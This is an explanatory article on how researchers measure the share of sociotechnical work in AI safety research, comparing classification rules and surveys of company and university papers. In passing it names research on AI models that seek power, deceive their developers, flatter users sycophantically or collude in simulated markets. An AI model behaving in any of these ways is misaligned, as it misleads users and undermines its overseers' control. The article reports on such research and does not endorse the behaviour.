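# Measuring the share of sociotechnical work in AI safety publications and funding

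## What is being counted, and why people ask

AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers study the computations inside a model or write tests for it, while others study the hospitals, courts and offices where people use the finished product. Since 2020 several groups have tried to measure how the field divides its effort by sorting publications or grants into categories and calculating each category's share. The share of sociotechnical work attracts particular interest. This is work that studies or changes an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it. Model-centred work, by contrast, focuses on the model itself and draws its evidence from the model's training, internals, outputs or benchmark scores (results on standard tests).

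*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines why a chatbot sometimes stops behaving like the helpful assistant that its developers trained. The team told three language models whose internals outsiders can inspect to play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it produces an answer, and averaged them to give each character a position in a space of many dimensions. They then took the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour and subtracted the average for all the characters. This gives a direction, or axis, in that space, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default persona at a given moment. In test conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the default, while therapy-like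 conversations and philosophical talk about AI made them drift away. Other language models played the users in the therapy-like conversations, so no distressed person took part, and a human read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. To limit drift, the method shifts the activations whenever the position along the axis falls below a set threshold, just far enough to bring it back up.

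The second paper, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at the largest referral hospital in western Romania and its affiliated university. Of these, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week to draft or edit clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. These regular users said they checked about 70% of the drafts line by line before putting them into the patient's record. Thirty-six of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding. Users who had already caught a serious error tended to check more, as did those who trusted the tools less. Only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on using these tools.

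The evidence is modest. Staff at one centre reported their own habits at one time, so the survey cannot show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who check less come to trust more. A skipped check also doesn't mean that an error reached a record, since experienced staff may save their attention for the risky passages. Stoiacovici and colleagues think safety depends on what staff do between receiving a draft and putting it into the patient's record. They recommend that the hospital set rules for checking and monitor whether staff follow them. A better model would reduce the errors in the drafts, but somebody would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

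### The criticism behind the counts

Critics suspect that AI safety has a great deal of the first sort of work and very little of the second. Their best-known argument began in a neighbouring field, fair machine learning, which tries to build algorithms that satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness. Computer scientists learn early to abstract, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit is useful for writing software but can leave out what determines whether an outcome is fair.

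The running example is the risk score that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A designer may be able to guarantee that, at given thresholds, the score keeps racial disparities below some limit. But judges make the final decision, and they follow such scores inconsistently. If a judge overrides the score more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee no longer applies to the decisions made in court.

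Selbst and colleagues listed five "traps" of this kind. Critics of AI safety can most readily borrow the solutionism trap, which is overlooking the possibility that the best answer to a problem involves no technology. A designer who starts from the algorithm and works outwards can keep adding social context to the model without asking whether anybody should build it. Adding context may also not be enough. People may still disagree about what fairness requires, so that the code would build in one side of a political dispute, or the setting may be too complex to model. Selbst and colleagues argued that in such cases the right decision may be to shelve the tool.

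*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) applied the five traps to AI safety, fair machine learning and the design of autonomous machines that work alongside people. It gave AI safety some credit for considering effects on society at large, but criticized the field for doing so in a narrowly formal way and for limiting its social inquiry to catastrophes that threaten human survival.

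Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a blunter version of this argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They start from system safety, the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of the whole system in use, not of any one component. Accident investigators in that tradition have long known that a system can fail while every part works as specified. Kroll and colleagues open with the Challenger space shuttle, where a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the weakness, but the organisation did not act on it. By this reasoning, a good score on a safety benchmark is necessary, but it describes a component and does not establish that a hospital or court using the model is safe. Kroll and colleagues say that AI safety research "largely" tries to make components more reliable, to demand more of them, or to perform audits and paperwork whose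 effect on risk nobody has validated.

"Largely" describes a proportion, as does "almost all", the phrase Selbst and colleagues used, without a count, for the fairness papers that drew the system too narrowly. Measuring the share therefore looks like a way to test such claims. If half of all safety papers studied people and institutions, the critics' description of the field would be wrong, and if only a few in a hundred did, the critics would have a figure to cite. It is less clear whether a low share would prove the rest of their case, since Selbst and colleagues criticized the general method of fairness research and thought most of the individual papers excellent on their own terms.

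### The share as a fraction

Written out, the measurement is simple:

share of sociotechnical work = sociotechnical work counted ÷ all work counted

Anyone measuring this share has to make at least five choices before they can fill in the numerator or the denominator.

Anyone measuring this share must first define sociotechnical work, and researchers disagree on the definition. Many papers are borderline. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Half of the paper tests the assistant on benchmark questions with five different language models, which is model-centred work by any definition. In the other half, 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing the assistant's answers. They became more accurate overall, but sometimes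 gave up correct answers when the assistant was wrong. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when a citation did. This finding is about people relying on a machine, though it comes from a small experiment outside any clinic. The paper would count as sociotechnical if the definition required only human participants, but probably not if it required an organisation or institution.

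The corpus is the set of papers or grants that a study counts, and its limits can determine the result. A researcher who collects papers only from machine-learning conferences will miss the Romanian survey, which appeared in a health-care journal, however broad the definition. They will also miss reports, blog posts and policy papers that were not published in a journal or at a conference.

A person or a language model then reads each item's title, abstract or full text and assigns the item to a category using a codebook, a set of written rules. Both make mistakes, and both have less information when they read only the title.

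The measured share also depends on the unit counted. Papers are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a two-page workshop paper the same weight as a paper based on three years of fieldwork. Citations measure attention from other researchers, headcount measures the workforce, and money measures what funders chose to support.

The last choice is the denominator. The same ten papers can be a share of a company's safety publications, of all AI safety research, or of all AI research, and these totals differ greatly.

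An invented example shows how much the choices can change the answer. Suppose a study collects 100 safety papers and finds that 10 are sociotechnical. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 ÷ 100 papers | 10% |
| Category: a stricter rule drops four experiments with users | 6 ÷ 100 papers | 6% |
| Corpus: the study adds 20 papers from medical and law journals, 15 of them sociotechnical | 25 ÷ 120 papers | 21% |
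| Labels: the reader overlooks three sociotechnical papers | 7 ÷ 100 papers | 7% |
| Unit: citations, at 20 for each sociotechnical paper and 50 for each of the others | 200 ÷ 4,700 citations | 4% |
| Unit: money, at $50,000 for each sociotechnical paper and $200,000 for each of the others | $0.5 million ÷ $18.5 million | 3% |
| Denominator: all 2,000 AI papers of the same year | 10 ÷ 2,000 papers | 0.5% |

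Only the row on labels contains an error. The other rows are correct answers to different questions, and a reader who sees only the percentage in a headline cannot tell which question the researchers asked.

### Who uses the figures

A funder with a fixed budget would want to know which kinds of work have plenty of support and which have little, because an extra grant may do more in a neglected area. A low share of publications or funding is a reason to look at an area more closely, but it doesn't show whether good projects there are waiting for money or whether the area deserves more.

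Critics use counts to show what a field leaves out. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted conference papers with a language model's help to support an argument that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed. Silva's focus is narrower than sociotechnical work in general, but the reasoning is the same. Researchers claim that their field protects people, and counting its papers shows which people and harms those papers mention.

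Researchers also publish such figures while defending their own priorities. In an early example, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wanted to measure the field to show where new research was most valuable. They divided AI safety into technical safety, ethics and policy. Technical safety covered specifying what a system is for, making it robust, and monitoring and controlling it in operation. They searched three academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, using a separate query for each topic.

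They found that work on ethics had grown steadily since 2003, but that there was no significant volume of policy work until 2018. Interpretability, the effort to make a model's decisions understandable, contributed most to the field's growth. The top-ranked technical journal had published 249 of the articles they found, and the leading ethics journals had published 32 each. They gave no ranking for policy because there was too little to rank. They concluded that the field had a "severe lack" of research into concrete policies.

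That conclusion needs some care, even as a claim about the past. Juric and colleagues published charts of growth but did not calculate a percentage share. Their policy query had only two phrases, "AI policy" and "AI governance", so it would have missed a legal article on liability for automated car crashes unless the article used one of them. The ethics query was wider and included "friendly AI" and papers on existential risk from AI, which other researchers might well have classified as technical safety or policy. The team refined the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, but this check doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. They acknowledged that the queries could produce counts that were too high or too low, that they had not read all the papers, and that much of the field's thinking appeared on blogs or was not public.

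The complaint about policy also rested partly on judgement. They wrote that there were many papers on AI governance but that concrete proposals were missing, which a search query can't establish. The counts didn't determine their priorities either. They named value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human ones, as the most important subject in the long term, mainly because they argued that a system that shares human goals has no motive to do harm. A reader who started from the courtroom example could accept every chart in the paper and still rank the subjects differently.

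The paper's data end in 2019, so it covers the field's early years and does not show its present balance. Its three categories also make sociotechnical work hard to measure. A philosophical essay on machine morality counts as ethics even if it never mentions an actual organisation. The Romanian survey of how staff check a chatbot's drafts would not have clearly fitted any of them, because it does not study a model's robustness, moral theory or legislation.

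## Deciding which work is sociotechnical

There are at least five rules for recognising sociotechnical work, based on what a project studies, what evidence it uses, its topic, whether it concerns a system already in use, and where its remedy would act. They classify many projects the same way, but differ on enough of them to change the measured share.

### Sorting by what a project studies

The clearest rule of this kind comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to organise the many ways of testing generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. They borrowed from system safety the idea that context determines whether a capability causes harm, and sorted evaluations of a system's performance or effects into three layers by what they analyse. Their running example is misinformation.

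The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as the training data, the model, its outputs and the filters around it. To study misinformation at this layer, researchers could measure how often a chatbot makes false statements. They might use a benchmark, ask human annotators to rate the answers, or have testers deliberately provoke failures (adversarial testing).

The human interaction layer covers people's experience of the system. A false statement may mislead one reader but not another, depending on who they are, what they want and whether the application marks its text as synthetic. Researchers could test this by showing participants the output and then measuring what they believe. This layer also includes studies of overreliance, of how well a person and a system perform together, and of the harm that disturbing material does to the people who label it.

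The systemic impact layer covers AI's effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Researchers might study whether AI-generated falsehoods reduce trust in the news, and whether fact-checking organisations limit the damage. They can use pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations. Weidinger and colleagues also included effects on small systems, such as an AI tool's effect on the care that one clinic provides.

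The rule gives mostly clear answers for the papers in the previous section. The experiments on persona drift by Lu and colleagues belong in the capability layer, because language models played the users and Weidinger and colleagues required human participants for the human interaction layer. In 2023 they thought simulated participants were too unproven to support decisions about real systems, but anyone writing a codebook now should reconsider that judgement. The experiment in which physicians consulted a skin-disease assistant belongs in the human interaction layer. The Romanian survey could go in either of the two outer layers, since it covered both individual habits and the hospital's lack of guidance. If both layers count as sociotechnical, that uncertainty doesn't affect the share.

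Sorting by object has the advantage that a study of nurses gets the same label in a medical journal as at a machine-learning conference. The main difficulty is that the boundaries between the layers are not sharp, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged. Adversarial testing normally measures the model, but researchers who record how hard the testers found it to misuse the model are also studying human interaction. A model's electricity use is a capability measure, while a data centre's effect on the local water supply is a systemic one. Annotators who rate a model's answers are helping to evaluate its capabilities, but a survey of how the rating work affects annotators is about people. To classify a paper, a reader has to know what the researchers wanted to find out, and the title is often too short to explain it.

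### What the count by layer found

Weidinger and colleagues then counted evaluations by layer. They included every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative AI system. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The two outer layers therefore made up 14.4% of the total.

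This figure is historical, and its denominator contained only evaluations. It therefore left out most research on model internals and training methods, as well as proposals for regulation. The team also defined safety broadly. Their list included 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, many of which other researchers would classify as ethics.

The list also depended on what one group of people had come across. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the first review, dealt with this by searching academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations for work published from 2018 to 15 December 2023. They also went through developers' technical documentation and invited submissions. They sorted more than 200 evaluations into the same layers and again found that most examined a model's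 outputs in isolation. The outer layers were better represented for some risks, including socioeconomic harm, environmental harm and the loss of personal autonomy.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count that uses all three layers. The closest is *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 791 measures of ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and trust, from 257 papers, mostly in computing. It labelled each measure by the part of an AI system it assessed. Of the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the interaction between users and output, and 16.2% the data or input. These figures add up to more than 100% because one measure could have several labels.

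The two counts do not show that the human interaction share rose from 9.1% to 25.4%. Rismani and colleagues searched only for papers published up to August 2023, so their material is no more recent than the DeepMind team's. They counted measures, and one paper could supply several. They also included non-generative AI systems and 84 measures of trust, almost all of which involve users.

More recent evidence covers only benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% tested the model in isolated, single-turn exchanges and 89% used fixed data prepared in advance. Most benchmarks would fall in the capability layer anyway, so the review shows how little of the context of use benchmark designers include, but not how many studies of users or institutions other researchers were publishing at the same time.

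### Sorting by evidence, topic or stage

A person with little time may prefer to classify papers by where their data came from. Silva labelled several kinds of evidence from outside the model, including human studies, data from participants, deployed systems and audits. Authors usually mention such evidence in the abstract, and two readers are likely to agree on whether a paper includes a survey. This rule also fits the critics' complaint that researchers draw conclusions about safety without observing anyone using the system.

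However, people can take part in a study without being its subject. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites a count by McKee in which about 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, involved human data between 2021 and 2023. That count covers all AI research, and a paper could involve human data merely because volunteers scored some outputs. Safety evaluations raise the same problem. According to the 2024 paper, when they do involve people, the participants are often red-teamers, who attack the model on purpose and may behave quite differently from ordinary users.

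A strict evidence rule that required participants, deployed systems or audits would also exclude legal and conceptual work. For example, it would leave out the paper on abstraction by Selbst and colleagues, which makes its case by argument.

Sorting by topic is quicker still, because someone can decide that governance, fairness and labour are sociotechnical and then search for those words. But counting all fairness research as sociotechnical would bring in a lot of model-centred work, including the kind that Selbst and colleagues criticized. Of the 367 fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues found, 87.5% assessed the model or its output.

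The choice of topic categories can also determine the result before any papers are counted. Silva's codebook has separate classes for AI ethics and AI safety, with labour and data work under ethics, and scalable oversight and multi-agent safety under safety. It classifies research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva acknowledged that this made the finding that research on race falls under ethics "partly true by construction", and added measures that did not depend on the class. A share calculated from the safety class alone would exclude studies of data workers from both the numerator and the denominator.

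Another possibility is to count only post-deployment research, which studies AI systems in actual use. This stage matters because, according to *Navigating the uncharted* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reliable data are lacking on how different sectors use advanced AI, why they use it and what happens as a result. Laboratory experiments can't supply this information. The institute has set up a team to map such use, including unapproved uses and uses that developers did not expect.

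The stage rule is too narrow and too loose as a definition of sociotechnical work. It excludes research on the people who label training data, research on how a hospital chooses a product, and pilot studies meant to prevent harm before a full release. If worded carelessly, it also includes any benchmark run on a commercial chatbot, even though the chatbot's users play no part in the test. The rule should require data about use, not just a product that is already on sale.

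### Sorting by where the remedy acts

The remaining rule is to ask what would have to change if people acted on the research. They might retrain the model, change an organisation's procedures, or alter something in society at large, such as a law or a market. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) made a similar distinction when it created a grants programme for systemic AI safety. It defines this field as aiming to understand and mitigate the broader societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains that the risks to people and society depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate, as well as on the models.

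The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for applicants, uses misinformation to show which kinds of project the programme would consider. The programme would not fund research into fine-tuning (further training) methods that make a model's statements more accurate, because that approach focuses on the model. It would consider research into ways to help people trust legitimate digital content even while AI outputs remain unreliable.

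The same guide says systemic AI safety draws on sociotechnical research, which it describes as a broader endeavour concerned with AI's impact on people and society. A study of whether lonely people become lonelier after months of using a chatbot would be sociotechnical even if it led to no proposal. It would come closer to systemic AI safety if the researchers examined how schools or health services could protect such users on a large scale.

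Some systemic AI safety work also falls outside sociotechnical research, so neither category fully contains the other. The guide suggests tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and automated systems that detect and respond to cyberattacks. Both could make society more resilient, but an engineer could develop either without studying any person or organisation.

The institute chose a wider range of projects than its definition describes. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that it picked 20 from more than 300 applications. One project at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, and another at Queen Mary University of London looks at workplaces. Both are sociotechnical by almost any rule. But the list also includes projects on the behaviour of AI agents in games, a theory of how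 AI should make hard choices, and a technical framework for running models confidentially. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes a further project, close to model-centred work, that will design evaluations for AI agents, look for ways to attack them and work towards certifying them. Counting all 20 projects as sociotechnical because of the programme's name would give too high a number.

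Sorting by remedy is useful because it matches a choice funders face between paying for better models and paying for better preparation around them. It works poorly for research that only measures something. Even when authors recommend a remedy, they may add it in the last line of an abstract, and it may have little to do with what they studied.

### Five borderline projects

Five invented projects show how far the rules can diverge.

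- In a sycophancy study, volunteers talk to an unreleased chatbot that tends to agree with whatever they say. The researchers measure whether the volunteers become surer of false beliefs, and recommend retraining the model.
- A scalable-oversight experiment looks for ways in which people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Volunteers act as judges while two models argue for opposite answers, and the researchers look for the debate format that gives the best training signal.
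- A survey of preference annotators, the workers whose choices between chatbot answers help train a model, asks about pay and distress. The researchers recommend changes at the companies that employ them.
- In a multi-agent simulation, AI agents trade in a model of a financial market. The researchers check whether the agents collude, and recommend that exchanges require every agent to carry an identifier.
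- An incident database collects reports of harm from AI systems in use, so that regulators and companies can respond.

In the table, a project passes the object test if it belongs in the human interaction or systemic impact layer, and the evidence test if its data come from participants, a deployed system or an audit. It passes the topic test if it concerns governance, fairness or labour, the stage test if it examines actual use, and the remedy test if it calls for a change in an organisation or in society.

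| Project | Object | Evidence | Topic | Stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy study | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scalable-oversight experiment | Arguable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Survey of preference annotators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-agent simulation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incident database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total that pass | 4 or 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

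Depending on the test, from one to five of the same five projects count as sociotechnical. If they were part of a corpus of 100 safety papers with only two other sociotechnical papers, and those two passed every test, the sociotechnical share would be 3% by stage and 7% by object.

Several of these verdicts are disputable. The judges in the oversight experiment resemble annotators, whose ratings Weidinger and colleagues treated as a method of testing capability, but the result also depends on how well a person and an AI system reason together, which is a question about human interaction. The market simulation passes because of its object of study, since Weidinger and colleagues listed simulations among the methods for studying systemic impact. A critic could reasonably object that no human trader or regulator took part.

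Classifying by topic excludes the sycophancy study only because the list of topics is short. The study would fit well in the AI Security Institute's human influence research area, which is separate from its societal resilience area. Adding "influence on users" to the list would make the study count as sociotechnical.

One response to such disagreements is to stop sorting papers into two groups. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) treated AI safety, fair machine learning and research on autonomous machines that work with people as different forms of sociotechnical inquiry. Researchers in all three fields must decide where a system ends and the world begins. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues proposed comparing the fields by what they value, how their models of a problem relate to real events, how they reach agreement and whom they include, and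 what they do when a design proves inadequate. They wrote that AI safety researchers tend to represent human preferences as probabilities that a machine can learn from behaviour, and so avoid deciding which values are at stake in a given setting.

This comparison reveals assumptions that a yes-or-no label would miss, including those in highly mathematical papers. But it describes the field without producing a percentage. If every safety paper is sociotechnical in some sense, the share is 100%, and a funder can't learn from that figure how many researchers have studied, for example, a hospital.

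### A model codebook

For measuring a share, the object is the best basis for the main category because it is closest to what people mean by sociotechnical work. Recording the results of the other four tests as separate labels is still useful, because a reader who prefers a narrower definition can then calculate a different share from the same data.

Existing codebooks offer some good habits. *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for describing evaluations of systems that combine people and AI, has readers mark each feature 1 or 0 and spells out near misses. For instance, printing a few examples does not count as qualitative analysis. Silva scored how central a concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note, through 2 for one of two equal goals, to 3 for the primary goal, and dropped papers that scored 1. A short codebook for sociotechnical work could combine these features:

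1. Definition. Count an item if a main aim is to study or change an AI system together with the people, organisations or institutions around it.
2. Include studies of how people use, supervise or rely on an AI system, and of how it affects them or the workers who help to build it. Include studies of AI in a particular organisation, sector or market, and simulations that model one. Include proposals for rules or procedures if they identify who would carry them out.
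3. Exclude work in which people only rate outputs, supply training data or attack a model, unless the authors also report findings about those people. Exclude simulations of AI agents in abstract games, and fairness tests that only compare a model's outputs. Exclude items that mention society only as motivation or in a closing recommendation.
4. Labels. Mark each of these 1 or 0, and allow several 1s: evidence from participants, from a deployed system, from an audit; topic of governance, fairness, labour; data about actual use; remedy in the model, in an organisation, in society.
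5. Mixed papers. Score the sociotechnical aim 1, 2 or 3, as Silva did. Count a paper that scores 2 or 3 once, in full. Publish a second share that counts only the papers that score 3.
6. Unclear cases. Mark the item "unclear", write down the reason, and publish the share both with and without such items.

Under these rules, the physicians' experiment with the skin-disease assistant scores 2 because half of the paper is a benchmark test. It therefore counts towards the first share but not the second. The sycophancy study, the annotator survey, the market simulation and the incident database all count. The oversight experiment stays "unclear" if the researchers report only which debate format worked best. It counts if they also analyse the judges, for example by examining which arguments misled them and why.

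## Counting the safety papers of AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also publish research on making those models safe. Two surveys sorted this research by topic, and both found that most of it was about the models themselves. But the surveys covered different kinds of work and calculated percentages from different totals, so a low figure in one does not confirm a low figure in the other.

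### Three companies, 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The classification is meant to help funders avoid paying for research that the companies would have done anyway.

The researchers drew up 11 categories after reading existing research agendas and consulting experts. They then looked for papers on the companies' websites and searched titles on a large preprint server for safety-related terms. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They put papers that fitted several categories into the one that fitted best. The corrected survey has 80 papers, while the first version, published earlier in September 2024, had only 61 because of a code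 error.

| Category | What the researchers try to do | Papers in first version | Papers after correction | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of people's judgements in training, including where people struggle to assess the output | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 17 | 19 | 24% |
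| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match the information it has learned | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to today's training methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 2 | 3% |
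| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are history. They stop in July 2024, so they don't show what the companies work on now.

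### What the survey set aside

Nearly everything in the table is model-centred, but Delaney and colleagues excluded most research on people and institutions before they began counting. The survey therefore can't show that the three companies neglected those subjects. In their introduction, Delaney and colleagues set aside three kinds of work: deployment corrections, which reduce the risk from systems already released; technical AI governance, which supplies tools for enforcing rules or protecting models from theft; and systemic AI safety.

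The survey also covered only risks of large-scale misuse or accidents. It excluded tests for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations, and the monitoring of models after release. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate the sociotechnical share, or to conclude that it is zero.

A few of the 80 papers might still count as sociotechnical under the codebook in the previous section. For example, the human feedback category includes papers on debate experiments, which would qualify if they also reported findings about the human judges. Nobody appears to have checked the 80 papers for this.

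The zero for multi-agent safety is the easiest figure to misuse. A reader could take it to mean that the companies published nothing on topics such as AI systems trading in a market, which would be partly about institutions. Delaney and colleagues warned that the figure understates the companies' work. Google DeepMind researchers had built Melting Pot, which tests how AI systems cooperate in simulated social situations, but a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. Other relevant papers had a first author from outside the company, or the company's website didn't link to them. Even without these gaps, finding none among only 80 papers would leave considerable uncertainty about the true share.

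The search also missed work in the large categories. Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) shared the survey on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated in a comment that the survey had missed about half of his company's interpretability output in the period, and listed several examples. Delaney replied that neither search had found most of those papers and that adding them by hand would treat the companies unequally.

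The survey included Anthropic's short interpretability updates because Anthropic's website described them as papers, but it left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Delaney said he preferred to accept each company's own description. That rule is consistent, but it lets a company raise its count by changing a label on its website. Conmy also thought the human feedback category was too broad and took in almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning something.

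None of this changes the broad picture of what the survey covered, since human feedback and interpretability together make up 50 of the 80 papers. But it makes small differences between categories unreliable. Just correcting the code raised the number of unlearning papers from zero to two.

### Guessing at what companies don't publish

Companies keep some safety research to themselves, whether to protect a commercial advantage, to avoid helping attackers or because writing a paper takes time. To allow for this, Delaney and colleagues asked what a company would gain from research in each category, however much it had published. They considered three incentives:

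- Reputation. Customers and potential employees may prefer a company that is known for safety, and an accident would do it harm.
- Regulation. A company may need the research to comply with present or future rules.
- Usefulness. Some safety research also makes the product better.

Human feedback does well on all three criteria, because training on people's preferences makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend anyone or give advice on committing crimes. Robustness also does well, because customers won't use an unpredictable system for important work. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies were especially likely to keep robustness research private, since a paper on resisting attacks can help attackers, so they concluded that the area was probably less neglected than its ten papers suggested.

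The survey named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas likely to progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or academics. Companies have weak incentives to work on them. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model as a model organism may alarm the public, give lawmakers a reason to regulate and create evidence that it knew about a danger. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it. Safety by design takes too long to benefit a company.

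This is informed guesswork about unpublished research. It explains why companies wrote so much about human feedback, but it is a weaker explanation for interpretability, the second-largest category, since most customers never see that work and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, and suggested that its values and history might be the reason. However, they had left companies' values out of the analysis because, they said, nobody could tell how values would affect the choice between categories.

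Some later evidence also goes against the forecast for model organisms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reports that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentor outside researchers on model organisms projects. They also mentor work on controlling untrusted AIs, which Delaney and colleagues did expect companies to take up if outsiders showed that it was promising. Mentoring takes fewer resources than running a research programme, so this isn't proof of a large effort, but companies evidently don't avoid work on model organisms.

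Delaney and colleagues did not apply the three incentives to sociotechnical work. A study showing that users become dependent on a chatbot could damage a company's reputation and invite regulation, and acting on its findings might reduce use of the product. A study of why hospital staff miss errors could help sell the product to hospitals. Incentives might therefore push companies towards some sociotechnical questions and away from others.

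### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included the research on deployed systems that the earlier survey had set aside. They compared research from January 2020 to March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research at six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. A peer-reviewed version by Strauss and colleagues, published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, uses the same papers.

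They first searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for work from these institutions whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including items that Delaney and colleagues had collected. This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI.

To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept those that used at least one word from a long list that included "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust". An OpenAI language model then screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers and rejected about two-thirds of them. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The model assigned each paper to one of eight categories. Unlike the categories in the earlier survey, these included policy and governance,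 ethics and bias, and the effects of products on society. The paper names the language model differently in different passages, which would make the work harder to repeat.

For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which credits an institution with a share of each paper equal to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This prevents a long list of authors from inflating the count, and it shrinks the totals considerably. The adjusted totals for safety are 255 company papers and 438 university papers, or 693 in all. For generative AI, they are 1,527 and 3,578, respectively.

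Companies published fewer papers than the universities but received more citations, about 120,000 compared with 79,000. Their safety work concentrated on alignment and testing, while policy and the effects of products on users remained minor subjects. Strauss and colleagues wrote that their results broadly confirmed earlier findings, including those of the 2024 survey. That is reasonable for the emphasis on alignment but can't be true of the neglect of deployed systems, because the 2024 survey excluded research on such systems.

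### What the 4% is a share of

The best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of deployment. Strauss and colleagues got these figures from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, not from the eight categories. The search covered eight topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and behavioural risks such as persuasion and addiction. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers after adjusting for authorship.

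The shares are percentages of all generative AI papers, 1,527 from the companies and 3,578 from the universities, including papers on making models faster, cheaper or more capable. Only about 17% of the companies' papers concerned safety, so if all of those addressed these topics, the companies' share would still be about 17%, unless they also addressed them in other papers.

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers by the same team, opens by saying that "only 4% of generative AI papers address real-world deployment impacts". This wording makes the figure harder to interpret because the 4% applies to companies alone. The figure for companies and universities together is just under 6%. The keyword search also measured how often papers mentioned certain topics, which is different from studying real-world effects.

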